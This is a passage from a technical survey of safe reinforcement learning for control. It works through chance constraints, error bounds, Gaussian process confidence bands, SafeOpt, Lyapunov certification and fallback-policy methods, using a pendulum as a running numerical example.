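With several constraints, the designer divides the permitted risk equally among them. If each of n constraints fails with probability at most r/n, the chance that at least one fails is at most r, even if the failures are related. This makes the controller slightly too cautious. A pendulum near its upper speed limit has almost no chance of breaking the lower limit in the next step, yet half of the permitted risk is assigned to the lower limit. As a result, the controller stays about 0.03 radians per second further from the upper limit than it needs to.

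The conversion is a standard tool. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control* (Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues, 2021) uses the same inequality and the same equal division of risk for a linear plant with exactly known matrices, where the only randomness is the agent's exploration noise. Okawa and colleagues add the random disturbance and the term δ.

### Explore, stay or return

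At every step the agent applies one of three kinds of input:

- It explores if the state is safe and the inequality would hold without exploration noise. The input is the policy's recommendation plus noise, and the agent limits the noise so that the inequality still holds.
- It stays if the state is safe but the recommended input fails the inequality even without noise. The agent then ignores the policy and applies an input that keeps the next state in the safe set with the required probability.
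- It returns if the state is already outside the safe set. The agent applies a precomputed sequence of inputs that brings the plant back within τ steps with probability at least ξ.

For the pendulum, τ is 2 and ξ is 0.9998.

From a safe state, the next state must be safe with a probability somewhat higher than η, because one violation can last for several steps. If 2.5% of the steps that begin in the safe set lead out of it, and each excursion lasts two steps, the rod spends almost 5% of its time outside. Okawa and colleagues therefore require the probability

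p(k) = (η/ξ^k)^(1/τ)

for a step that begins in a safe state at time k. The root accounts for the length of an excursion, and the factor ξ^k accounts for return sequences that fail. They prove that the chance constraint then holds at every step of the run. With η = 0.95, the requirement is 97.5% at the first step and rises to 98.4% at the last.

The inequality also shows how to find the stay and return inputs. To stay, the agent needs any input u for which

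d_j − h_j · (Ax(k) + Bu + μ_w) − δ_j ≥ Φ⁻¹(q′) · √(h_jᵀΣ_w h_j)

holds for every constraint j, where q′ is the required probability after the division of risk. To return, it needs a sequence of τ inputs that satisfies a similar inequality for the state τ steps ahead, with Δ_j in place of δ_j and with the variances of τ disturbances added up. The unknown inputs enter both inequalities linearly, so an ordinary linear programming solver can find them.

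The pendulum is simple enough to need no solver. The stay input is a torque of −ζ/0.15, where ζ is the current speed. According to the linear model, this torque stops the rod within one step, apart from the push. The return sequence applies the same torque once and then no torque. (The printed formulas also correct for the mean push on the angle, which is zero. A correction for the mean push on the speed would make more sense, but the inequalities hold either way.)

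### The pendulum in numbers

At the first step the required probability is 97.47%, which permits a total risk of 2.53%. Split equally between the two speed limits, this is about 1.27% each, so each limit must hold with probability 98.73%. The corresponding normal quantile is about 2.24.

Without exploration noise, the only randomness in the speed is the push, with a deviation of 0.1. The inequality for the upper limit becomes

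6 − predicted speed − 0.735 ≥ 2.24 × 0.1

so exploration stops once the predicted speed passes about 5.04 radians per second. Most of the lost range, 0.735 out of 0.96, pays for the gravity that the model leaves out. The predicted speed includes the average push of 0.5. If the policy recommends no torque, the agent can explore only at current speeds between −5.54 and 4.54.

Exploration noise of deviation σ in the torque adds 0.15σ to the deviation of the speed. At a predicted speed of 5.0, the remaining distance is 0.265, and the inequality requires

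√((0.15σ)² + 0.1²) ≤ 0.265/2.24

which permits a σ of up to about 0.42 newton-meters. Lower speeds leave room for much more noise:

| Predicted speed (radians per second) | Largest deviation of the torque noise (newton-meters) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.2 |
| 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 5.0 | 0.42 |
| above 5.04 | no exploration |

These limits tighten a little during a run. By the last step, the quantile has risen to 2.42, exploration stops at 5.02, and the noise at a predicted speed of 5.0 can have a deviation of at most 0.30.

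Okawa and colleagues say that one advantage of per-step probabilities is that an engineer can use them to calculate the probability that a sequence of steps is safe. The 95% figure alone guarantees little over a whole run. The requirement p(k) is more useful because it holds from every safe state, regardless of how the plant got there. If the disturbances are independent, the probability of a run without a violation is at least the product of all the p(k), which is about 13% for 100 steps.

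### Why the motor has to be strong

The method can omit the invariant set only if a stay input exists in every safe state. In the earlier example with hard bounds, a designer who left gravity out of the model could not certify any state because the motor was too weak. Okawa and colleagues also leave gravity out, and their pushes have a large average in one direction, but their proof still works because it assumes no torque limit.

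The stay torque at 5 radians per second is 33 newton-meters, but the standard pendulum in Gymnasium, the successor to the Gym library, allows only 2. Okawa and colleagues do not state a torque limit for their pendulum.

A smaller braking torque would also work, but 2 newton-meters is too little. When the rod turns at a speed of exactly 6, the motor has to cancel the average push of 0.5, the worst-case effect of gravity of 0.735 and the 0.22 that the quantile adds, which takes about 9.7 newton-meters. With a limit of 2 newton-meters, the inequality has no solution once the current speed exceeds about 4.84, so the agent can be in a safe state that has no permitted exploratory input and no stay input. The return inputs need even more torque in principle, because a normally distributed push can carry the rod to any speed and the definition requires a return from every speed.

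A designer with a weaker motor could shrink the set in which the agent may explore, but would then have to compute an invariant set again. Alternatively, the designer could build the motor's limits into the safety check. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (Fikri, 2026) does this for plants with a single motor. Each safety constraint permits a range of torques, the motor's limits define another range, and the filter computes where all the ranges overlap. If there is no overlap, the calculation proves that no available torque meets all the constraints. A further test can show that the motor is strong enough throughout a region of states.

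Fikri simulated a two-wheeled balancing robot with a torque limit of 1.18 newton-meters. The filter kept the linear model safe in all 16 extreme combinations of model errors, using torques of up to 1.173 newton-meters. The method also handles limits on position and tilt, which Okawa and colleagues' fourth assumption excludes, but it requires a hard bound on how fast the disturbance can change.

### What the earlier method assumed

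The 2022 method extends the one in *Automatic Exploration Process Adjustment for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Okawa, Sasaki and Iwane, 2021), which was first presented at a 2020 conference. The earlier method uses the same three-way rule and linear model with an error bound, but it leaves out disturbances, so exploration is the only source of randomness.

It also assumes that the stay input is always zero, meaning that if the state is safe and the agent does nothing, the next state is safe too. The pendulum violates this assumption even without pushes, because gravity alone can carry a fast rod past the limit. In the earlier paper, Okawa and colleagues acknowledged that few systems may satisfy the assumption by themselves, and suggested adding a simple feedback controller designed from whatever the engineer knows. The return inputs also had to be known beforehand and certain to succeed.

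The newer method replaces both assumptions with the inequalities for the stay and return inputs, and a return may now fail with a small probability. It also needs error bounds only in the directions that the constraints measure, whereas the earlier method needed a bound for every component of the state.

The earlier test plant was artificial. It had two state variables and was built so that the state shrinks toward the origin when the input is zero. The agent had to keep the first variable between −10 and 10 with 95% probability at each step, over 15,000 episodes of 15 steps. With a fixed noise deviation of 1, it met the requirement but learned slowly. With a fixed deviation of 10, it learned quickly, but the share of safe episodes fell below 95% at some steps. With the adjustable noise, it learned quickly and kept that share above 95% throughout.

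Research that gives up other knowledge often still assumes that doing nothing is safe. Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control*, also consider normally distributed disturbances and linear chance constraints. Their agent is given only an upper limit on the size of the matrices A and B. It estimates both from data, computes the best policy under an optimistic reading of the estimates, and mixes that policy with the zero input until it can verify that the result is safe. The extra cost compared with the best linear controller grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, which is the best possible rate.

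The agent can start safely because Hutchinson and colleagues assume that the plant is stable under zero input and satisfies every constraint with a margin. A known controller with these properties can replace the zero input. They also assume that the plant is exactly linear. For the pendulum, a designer would therefore need a safe controller instead of an error bound, and would have to use a model class that excludes the true, nonlinear form of gravity's effect.

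### The two simulations

Okawa and colleagues tested the 2022 method on the pendulum and on a robot arm with two motors. On each plant they ran the learning algorithm DDPG ten times, with 100 episodes of 100 steps in each run. They then repeated the test with the earlier method, using zero as the stay input.

The constraints limit each of the arm's two links to a speed of 6 radians per second. The linear model again leaves out gravity, which can change one link's speed by 1.15 per step and the other's by 0.40. With these error bounds and the arm's smaller pushes, exploration stops at predicted speeds of about 4.80 and 5.57, respectively.

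Both methods lowered the cost during training. With the new method, the state was safe in at least 95% of episodes at each of the 100 steps, on both plants. With the earlier method, that share fell below 95% on both plants.

The comparison does not isolate the value of knowing the disturbance, because the earlier method assumes that zero input is safe. This is false for both plants even without any disturbance. On the arm, for example, gravity can add 1.15 per step to the first link's speed, while friction at the speed limit removes only 0.72. The earlier method may therefore have failed because of the disturbance, the false assumption about zero input, or both.

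The new method's own results are stronger evidence. They show that an agent can lower its cost under these restrictions while the simulated plant satisfies the constraints as often as the proof guarantees. But the team gave the controller both the exact distribution of the simulated disturbances and error bounds derived from the simulated plant's equations, so the assumptions about the disturbances and the model error were true by construction.

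Okawa and colleagues name two limitations. The plant and the disturbance must satisfy the four assumptions, and the extra calculations at each step could be too slow for a small embedded computer. They leave tests in real environments to future work.

### The error bound requires an exact input matrix

The third assumption is much stronger than it looks. The approximation error has two parts:

e(x, u) = (f(x) − Ax) + (G(x) − B)u

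The bound δ_j has to hold for every input, however large. If B is even slightly wrong about the input's effect on a constraint in a single state, a large enough input can make the error exceed any finite δ_j. The assumption can therefore hold only if B gives the input's effect on each constraint exactly, so that h_j · G(x) equals h_j · B in every state.

The bound must also hold for every state, which rules out errors that grow with the state. If the designer gets a friction coefficient slightly wrong, the error is proportional to the speed and has no finite bound.

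Both test plants meet this condition. In the models of the pendulum and the arm, the matrix B equals the plant's true G. The arm's model also contains the exact friction terms, so its only error is gravity, which is bounded. The artificial plant in the earlier paper also has an exact B.

Okawa and colleagues say their method has an advantage over that of Cheng and colleagues because it needs only partial knowledge of how the input acts. As they state the assumption, however, the only effects of the input that can be unknown are those in directions that no constraint measures, such as the direct effect of torque on the pendulum's angle. Zhou and colleagues' criticism of methods with a fully known input term therefore applies here too.

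The robot arm shows how easily a real machine breaks the condition. The arm's full equations contain coupling terms, because moving one link pushes on the other. These terms make the effect of each voltage depend on the angle between the links, so no constant B can be exact. Okawa and colleagues removed the coupling from both the controller's model and the simulated plant. They justify this on the grounds that the terms are small when the links turn at about 1 radian per second, but some of the terms grow with speed, and the constraints allow speeds of up to 6 radians per second.

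Taking the bound only over the states and inputs that can occur could make it finite, but it may still be large. Suppose the rod weighs 0.83 kilograms instead of 1, so that each newton-meter changes its speed by 0.18 instead of 0.15. To cover the stay torque of 40 newton-meters at the speed limit, the bound has to grow from 0.735 to 1.935, and exploration then stops at a predicted speed of 3.84 instead of 5.04. The exploration noise would also need a cutoff, since a normal distribution has no largest value.

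Bounding the effect of the input separately is better. Suppose the designer knows that one newton-meter has an effect between 0.12 and 0.18. In any given state the effect is a fixed number b, so the next speed apart from gravity is still normally distributed, with a mean that includes the term bv and a variance of (bσ)² + 0.1². The agent can check the inequality at b = 0.12 and b = 0.18. If it holds at both, it holds for every value in between, because the required margin is a convex function of b.

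This repair has only small drawbacks. If the policy recommends no torque and the predicted speed is 5.0, the permitted noise falls from 0.42 to 0.35 newton-meters. The torque needed to stay safe at the speed limit rises from 9.7 to 12.2 newton-meters.

Other methods already treat the input's effect in this way. *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a controller that is given positive lower and upper limits on the strength of each input and adapts to the true value. Dean, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, start from rough estimates of both A and B, with a limit on the error of each. Their controller adds bounded noise to its inputs to learn about the plant, while satisfying every constraint for all disturbances up to a fixed size. They call such prior knowledge indispensable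 for any kind of safety guarantee.

When the errors in the model's matrices are bounded, uncertainty about the next state grows with the size of the state and input. *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2021) notes that a single worst-case margin is therefore very conservative when the permitted ranges of state and input are wide. The paper proposes recomputing the margin at each step from the current state, so that it allows for a large error only when the state is large.

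Some recent methods still require an exact B. Fikri excludes errors in B from the formal guarantee unless they behave like a separate, bounded disturbance. Fikri states this condition explicitly, whereas it is only implicit in the bound of Okawa and colleagues.

### Errors that differ from one step to the next

The bound Δ_j for the return sequence has a different problem, which is that it covers only errors that are the same at every step. Over two steps, the matrix A multiplies the first error before the second is added, so the total is Ae(k) + e(k+1). Okawa and colleagues use this form in their proof, but their assumption bounds only (A + I)e, which is the total when both errors equal e.

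These two quantities can be very different. Suppose a plant has one state variable, A = −1 and errors between −1 and 1. If the same error occurs at both of two steps, the second cancels the first, so Δ = 0 satisfies the assumption. But if the error is 1 at the first step and −1 at the second, the total is −2. A return sequence computed with Δ = 0 would leave no margin for this total, and the guaranteed probability of return could be far too high.

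The solution is to take the worst error at each step separately and add the results:

Δ_j ≥ sup |h_j · e| + sup |h_j · Ae| + … + sup |h_j · A^(τ−1)e|

where sup denotes the largest possible value over all states and inputs. Tube-based control accumulates disturbances in the same way, and the definition in *System Level Disturbance Reachable Sets and their Application to Tube-based MPC* (2021) allows a different disturbance at every step. Dean and colleagues likewise maximize over the disturbance of each step separately.

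The correction does not affect the two simulations. In the pendulum's model, an error in speed carries over unchanged to the next step, so the largest total is 0.735 + 0.735 = 1.47 whether or not the error repeats. In the arm's model, friction reduces the first error by 12% for one link and 20% for the other but never reverses its sign, so the worst case is still two errors in the same direction. The original bound fails on plants where an error can change sign as it carries over, such as one that overshoots and swings back within a step.

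## Assuming the plant is smooth and learning the rest

The error bound that Okawa and colleagues require is a single number for all states and inputs, and it does not shrink as the agent learns. A designer who assumes smoothness instead supplies a limit on how irregular the unknown part of the plant can be, and lets the agent learn that part. The agent's uncertainty then shrinks near the states and torques it has tried but stays large elsewhere.

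Like many others who take this view, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, write the plant as

x(k+1) = m(x(k), u(k)) + g(x(k), u(k))

where m is the nominal model and g is everything the model gets wrong. The model can be very crude, so in principle the designer need not write any equations. However, a cruder model leaves a larger g to learn.

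### The kernel and the norm bound

Cheng and colleagues' filter already used a Gaussian process to learn a pendulum's drift. To set one up, the designer chooses a kernel, a function k(z, z′) that expresses how similar g should be at two inputs z and z′. For a plant, z contains both the state and the action. In one dimension, a common choice is the squared-exponential kernel

k(z, z′) = exp(−(z − z′)² / (2ℓ²))

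where ℓ is the length scale. The kernel equals 1 for identical inputs, 0.61 for inputs one length scale apart and 0.01 for inputs three length scales apart.

Each kernel also defines a class of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). These functions are weighted sums of kernel bumps, f(z) = Σ αᵢ k(zᵢ, z), together with the limits of such sums. The RKHS norm of a sum measures its complexity:

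‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

The designer has to supply a number B such that ‖g‖ ≤ B. For the squared-exponential kernel with length scale ℓ, this bound keeps g between −B and B and implies a Lipschitz constant of B/ℓ, meaning that g changes by at most B/ℓ for each unit of distance between inputs. A function that falls from 1 to −1 over one length scale has a norm of at least 2.25, and one that does so over a tenth of a length scale has a norm of at least 20.

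### The confidence band

Suppose the agent has measured g at inputs z₁ to zₙ, with noise of standard deviation r, and has collected the results in a list y. The Gaussian process then gives the prediction μ and the uncertainty σ:

μ(z) = k(z)ᵀ (K + r²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + r²I)⁻¹ k(z)

Here K is the matrix of kernel values between the measured inputs, and k(z) is the list of kernel values between those inputs and z. The uncertainty depends on where the agent has measured, but not on the results.

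A safety proof needs a band μ(z) ± βσ(z) that contains the true g at every input and after every measurement, with probability at least 1 − δ. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, review several formulas for β. For r of at most 1, one that a computer can evaluate directly from the data is

β = B + √(2γ + 2 ln(1/δ)), with γ = ½ ln det(I + K/r²)

| Part | Meaning | Source |
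|---|---|---|
| B | Limit on the complexity of g | The designer's prior knowledge |
| r | Size of the noise, whose tails must be no heavier than those of a normal distribution | Knowledge of the sensors and the disturbance |
| γ | Information that the measurements provide about g | The kernel and the inputs tried |
| δ | Permitted chance that the band fails | The designer's choice |

Many proofs replace γ with the largest value it could take for the same number of measurements. This makes the band wider.

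When an agent learns from successive states of a plant, the random disturbance acts as noise in the measurements, so the designer must also know something about the disturbance.

The guarantee treats g as a fixed function, so the designer need not assume that g is a random draw from a Gaussian process. An ordinary 95% interval, with β of about 2, requires that assumption and covers only one input at a time.

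### How one measurement enlarges a safe set

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents SafeOpt, an algorithm that uses such bands to tune an unknown system safely. SafeOpt tries one setting x at a time and receives a noisy measurement of f(x). A setting is safe if f(x) is at least a threshold h. The designer supplies a kernel, the bound B, a Lipschitz constant L and at least one setting known to be safe.

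SafeOpt extends the safe set with a simple rule. Let low(x) be the lower edge of the band at a setting x that the algorithm has already certified. A new setting x′ is safe if

low(x) − L · |x − x′| ≥ h

because f cannot fall any faster than L allows.

Suppose an engineer uses a dial to tune how hard the motor swings the pendulum, and knows that position 0 is safe. Let f(x) be 6 minus the highest speed in a run at position x, averaged over the random pushes, and let h be 0. The engineer assumes a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of one dial unit, B = 2 and δ = 0.05. The average top speed then lies between 4 and 8 at every position, and L is 2. The top speed varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1.

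The first run, at position 0, reaches a top speed of 4.4, so the measured margin is 1.6. The formulas give

- μ(0) = 1.6/1.01 = 1.58
- σ(0) = √(1 − 1/1.01) = 0.0995
- γ = ½ ln 101 = 2.31
- β = 2 + √(4.62 + 5.99) = 5.26

The lower edge of the band at 0 is 1.58 − 5.26 × 0.0995 = 1.06. f can fall by at most 2 per dial unit, so falling from 1.06 to zero takes a distance of at least 0.53. The safe set therefore grows from a single position to the interval from −0.53 to 0.53. If the margin measured in a second run at 0.5 is 1.3, the upper end of the interval moves to 0.87.

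The engineer could also do without L and certify a position wherever the lower edge of the band is above zero. After the first run, this rule certifies only positions between −0.28 and 0.28. Sui and colleagues mention this option, and *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) modified SafeOpt this way to tune a drone's controller.

For its next trial, SafeOpt considers the certified settings that might have the highest f and those whose measurement might enlarge the safe set, and picks the one with the widest band. Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and the algorithm finds a nearly optimal setting among those it can reach. SafeOpt cannot cross an unsafe gap, so if the dial had a second safe range beyond a resonance that makes the rod swing too fast, the algorithm would never find that range.

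The guarantee applies to f, which in this example is an average over runs, so at a position where f is barely above zero, about half of the runs would still break the speed limit. An engineer who wants nearly every run to be safe has to raise the threshold h.

The original formula for β was also far more cautious. In this example it would multiply σ by well over 100 instead of 5.26, so the first run would not enlarge the safe set. Fiedler and colleagues infer from the description of the original experiments that those experiments used a smaller value, chosen heuristically.

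In those experiments, SafeOpt rarely tried unsafe settings. One test used recorded muscle responses from rats with spinal cord injuries, covering 351 electrical stimulations in 126 configurations. SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable configurations, while a standard optimizer without a safety rule soon chose an unsafe one. In tests on artificial functions, a simpler safe method sometimes got stuck because it never tried low-scoring settings at the edge of its safe set.

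SafeOpt treats a whole run as a single measurement, so the engineer has to reset the plant after each trial. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to a robot that has to travel between the states it explores and may skid. The robot may visit a state only if it can get there and back without passing through states that might be unsafe. The designer knows the probabilities of the robot's movements but not which states are dangerous, and also needs a norm bound for the unknown safety function and a safe starting set.

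### Certifying a region with a Lyapunov function

Berkenkamp and colleagues apply the band to the plant's dynamics, so the agent can learn from every step. They define safety as the ability to return to a target state and prove safety with a Lyapunov function v(x), which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If the policy lowers v at every step from every state in the region v(x) ≤ c, a plant that starts there stays there and converges to the target. For a mechanical system, energy is often a good candidate for v.

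The agent does not know the next state exactly, so it uses the worst case that the band permits. At each point of a grid of states, the policy's action u must satisfy

v(m(x, u) + μ(x, u)) + L_v β σ(x, u) < v(x) − L_Δ τ

The left side is an upper bound on v at the next state, where L_v is the Lipschitz constant of v. The term L_Δ τ accounts for the states between grid points, because every state is within τ of a grid point and L_Δ limits how quickly the change in v can vary from state to state.

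The agent repeatedly improves the policy, finds the largest c for which the check succeeds, and takes a measurement where the band is widest, provided the next state is certain to stay in the region as long as the band holds. As the band narrows, the check succeeds in more states and the region can grow. On a finite grid, the check cannot succeed very close to the target, where v is smaller than L_Δ τ, so it shows that the plant gets close to the target but not that it settles exactly there.

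The designer must provide the nominal model, B, the Lipschitz constants, v and an initial policy that stabilizes the plant in some small region. The plant must also be deterministic. Measurements may be noisy, but no disturbance may act on the state, which excludes the running example because of its random pushes.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum that had to balance upright with a motor too weak to recover from large angles. The nominal model was linear, with too low a mass and no friction. The policy was a neural network. The pendulum never fell during learning, and after 50 measurements the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one and was still inside the true safe region.

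They set β to 2 because the theoretical value was too conservative for efficient learning. They say the check then holds with high probability at each state separately, but not for all states at once. Fiedler and colleagues note that fixed values like this void the theoretical guarantee. The test therefore shows that the method can work with a narrower band than the theorem requires. Like Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the method scales poorly because it needs a grid of states.

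### Carrying the uncertainty through a plan

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) avoids the grid by checking only the plan that the agent is about to follow. The controller surrounds the planned states with ellipsoids that contain the true states with high probability. As in Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter, the plan must end in a region where a known backup controller keeps the plant safe, so the whole last ellipsoid must lie inside that region. The designer must supply the nominal model, the backup controller, its safe region and B.

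With one state variable and a linear nominal model, each ellipsoid is an interval, and its half-width follows the recursion

w(i+1) = a · w(i) + βσ + L_g · w(i)

The first term carries the existing uncertainty through the model. The second is the half-width of the band at the planned state. The third allows for the change in g between the planned state and the true one, where L_g is the Lipschitz constant of g. With a = 1, βσ = 0.05 and L_g = 0.2, the half-width of the state uncertainty is 0.05 after one step, 0.11 after two and 0.37 after five. Feedback corrections slow this growth, and a curved nominal model adds another term.

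The guarantee covers all steps together because the band holds for all inputs at once. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extends it to any number of separate runs. A survey, *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), contrasts this approach with methods that propagate the Gaussian process's probabilities from step to step. According to the survey, those methods are hard to reconcile with constraints that must hold at all times.

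Koller and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated pendulum near the upright position, using a nominal model with too low a mass and no friction. The agent started with 25 measurements from the safe region and aimed to learn as much as possible about the dynamics. With one-step plans, it could move only one step outside the safe region and soon stopped learning much. Four-step plans worked best. Five-step plans made the agent too cautious because the last ellipsoid became too large to fit inside the safe region. These experiments also set β to 2.

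Part of this caution is unnecessary. The ellipsoids allow the error to take its worst value at each step independently, even though g is a fixed function that gives the same error whenever the plant returns to the same state with the same input. The return sequence in Okawa and colleagues' method had the opposite problem, because it allowed only for errors that are the same at every step.

### Checking a policy on sampled plants

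*Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by drawing complete functions from the Gaussian process. Each draw is a candidate plant whose errors are consistent over time. The controller simulates its plan on every candidate and requires all the simulations to be safe with some margin. If at least one candidate lies within a small tolerance ζ of the true plant everywhere, a large enough margin makes the plan safe on the true plant too. The controller does not have to identify that candidate.

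Vignola and colleagues bring this idea to reinforcement learning. To keep the expected cost of each episode within its budget d, their agent would in principle have to find the worst plant inside the confidence band and check the policy there. That search is generally intractable, because the band contains infinitely many functions. The algorithm instead draws M candidate plants before learning begins and accepts a policy only if

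expected cost on candidate i ≤ d − Δ_ζ, for every i from 1 to M

where Δ_ζ is the margin for the tolerance. After each episode, the algorithm narrows the band and clips any part of a candidate that lies outside it. If the band contains the true plant, clipping can only move a candidate closer to it.

The algorithm chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that pass this test and are expected to provide enough new information. It stops exploring when no safe policy would provide enough information. Vignola and colleagues prove that it stops after a finite number of episodes and that the final policy is nearly optimal among the policies the agent can reach through safe changes.

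The designer must know the nominal model, the kernel and B, and the disturbance must be Gaussian. There must also be an initial policy that is safe by a margin on every plant that the prior knowledge allows. This last assumption is stronger than it may seem, because those plants include every function within B√k(z, z) of the nominal model, however irregular.

Smoothness therefore doesn't help the designer find the first safe policy. For example, if the nominal model leaves out gravity, the standard pendulum's motor is still too weak to guarantee safety.

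### How many samples the theorem requires

Prajapat and colleagues derive the required number of candidates in three steps, which Vignola and colleagues adapt. First, let exp(−φ(ζ)) be the probability that a random draw stays within ζ of the nominal model everywhere. Second, the true plant may differ from the nominal model, but the norm bound limits how much this difference lowers the probability of a close draw. For a plant with n state variables, a single draw is close to the true plant with probability at least

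p = exp(−n(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))

Third, the probability that all M draws miss is at most (1 − p)^M. This is no greater than δ if

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

For the pendulum, n is 2. With B = 2 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 163 draws even if the tolerance is so loose that φ is zero. If only one draw in a thousand stays within the tolerance for each state variable, the formula gives about 164 million. The number of draws rises faster than any power of 1/ζ for the squared-exponential kernel, and exponentially for the rougher Matérn kernels. Prajapat and colleagues used up to 20 million samples in a car example.

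The tolerance in Vignola and colleagues' theorem also has to be extremely small. Their margin is

Δ_ζ = ζ √n T² C / s

where T is the number of steps per episode, C is the largest cost of one step and s is the standard deviation of the disturbance. Suppose the pendulum runs for 100 steps with a cost of 1 for each violation, a budget of 5 and a disturbance of 0.1 in each state variable. To give up no more than one violation of that budget, ζ must be at most 0.000007. A random function almost never stays that close to the nominal model everywhere, so the required number of samples is far beyond what any computer could handle.

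A smaller disturbance makes this worse because s is in the denominator. The proof compares the probability distributions of the next state under two plants, and these distributions overlap less when the disturbance is smaller.

Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their Gaussian process experiments. They call the theorem's sample count a conservative worst-case bound and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

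### Results in simulation and on a race car

The Gaussian process version learned to swing up a simulated pendulum and a pole on a cart. The pendulum's cost was its speed, with a limit of 6, and the cart's cost was its distance from the center, with a limit of 1.5. Only the cart task required an initial dataset. In five runs of each task, the algorithm stayed within the limit in every episode and achieved nearly optimal rewards. A version that checked the policy using only the average prediction violated the limit in both tasks. On the pendulum, the algorithm also learned faster than ActSafe, an earlier method that only explores in its first episodes.

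The main experiments differed from the theorem in two ways besides the number of samples. They drew a fresh random error at every step instead of using consistent candidate plants, and the optimizer penalized violations instead of ruling them out. A separate comparison used the theorem's candidate plants, again with 30 samples, and no violations occurred in either task. Small violations occurred on the cart when the algorithm drew new candidates after every episode. The results support checking a policy on several plausible plants, but they do not show that 30 samples are enough on other plants.

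Gaussian processes become slow with large datasets, so for harder problems Vignola and colleagues used five neural networks in place of sampled functions. They state that the theorems do not carry over to this version. In five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot, it stayed within its cost limits throughout training. Each task had 25 runs, which started from data collected by a suboptimal and potentially unsafe policy. In the one task where the team varied the number of networks, five were enough, and adding more increased the safety margin but slightly reduced performance.

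The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that made 60 control decisions per second and had to reach a target behind a barrier of tires. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the budget allowed light contact. Before learning began, the team collected 25,000 transitions with a policy that was already safe but slow to earn reward, and the networks learned their first model of the car from these data. In three runs of 75 episodes, the car improved on its initial policy while its average cost stayed within the budget. A version that used only the networks' average prediction had higher costs.

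## A fallback policy in place of a model, or no plant knowledge at all

The race car in Vignola and colleagues' experiment began with a policy that was slow but safe. Some researchers make such a policy the main prior knowledge. An engineer trains a cautious policy in a simulator or from recorded data, and the agent falls back on it whenever its own plans become too risky. Other researchers give the agent neither a model nor a safe policy, and let it learn from violations which states are dangerous.

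### When to fall back

SOOPER, an algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, uses a fallback policy. Its safety constraint limits the expected total discounted cost of an episode to a budget d. A cost at step k is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is slightly below 1.

The agent's initial set of plausible models can come from a simulator, if the designer states how far the real plant may deviate from the simulator at each state and action. It can also come from a Gaussian process or a similar model fitted to recorded data.

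The algorithm uses this set to estimate what a retreat would cost. Let Q(x, u) be the highest expected cost, over all plausible models, of applying the action u in state x and then following the fallback policy for the rest of the episode. At step k, the agent may apply the action that its own policy recommends only if

C(k) + γ^k Q(x(k), u(k)) < d

where C(k) is the cost it has already incurred. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over and stays in control until the episode ends.

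Suppose the pendulum's budget allows five steps above the speed limit, the fallback policy brakes the rod, and discounting is negligible. The rod has exceeded the limit on two steps so far, and Q is 1.8 for the torque the agent's policy proposes. The total is 3.8, which is within the budget, so the agent applies the torque. Later in the run, the rod has exceeded the limit on three steps, and Q is 2.4 for the next proposed torque. The total of 5.4 is over the budget, so the agent brakes instead and keeps braking until the run ends.

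Wendl and colleagues prove by induction that this rule keeps the expected cost within the budget. The agent can switch to the fallback policy at the first step because that policy alone meets the budget on every plausible plant. If an action passes the test, the agent can also switch immediately afterwards and stay within the budget, so it still has a safe option if the next action fails. Yun and colleagues apply a similar test in their filter, but to a single model that they assume is exactly right.

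Finding the worst plausible model is intractable. SOOPER instead simulates the fallback policy on the average model and adds a penalty to the cost of every step, equal to λ times the model's uncertainty there. The theorem sets

λ = C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n) β / s

where n is the number of state variables, β is the multiplier of the confidence band, s is the standard deviation of the disturbance, and C is the larger of the highest cost per step and the kernel's maximum value. For a pendulum with γ = 0.99, β = 2, C = 1 and s = 0.1, λ is about 4,800. An uncertainty of 0.001 at a single step would then add 4.8 to the estimate, which is almost the whole budget. When Wendl and colleagues varied λ in a simulated task, larger values kept the cost within its limit more consistently and smaller values earned more reward.

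### Simulated episodes that end at the switch

The switching rule protects the plant but does not improve the agent's policy, so SOOPER also trains the agent on episodes simulated with its learned model. Each episode ends when the rule would call the fallback policy, and the agent receives a final reward equal to a cautious estimate of what the fallback policy would have earned from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid the switch when it can earn more by staying within the budget on its own. It also earns a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, because data from those states narrow the set of plausible models.

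These simulated episodes have no separate safety constraint, so a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can solve them. In two simulated tasks, an agent trained without the early endings kept incurring high costs, while SOOPER needed its fallback policy less and less often.

The proofs rest on four assumptions:

1. The disturbance is independent from step to step and normally distributed with mean zero.
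2. The dynamics, the reward and the cost are Lipschitz continuous, with known constants.
3. The unknown dynamics have an RKHS norm of at most B, a known number.
4. The fallback policy meets the budget on every model that is plausible at the outset.

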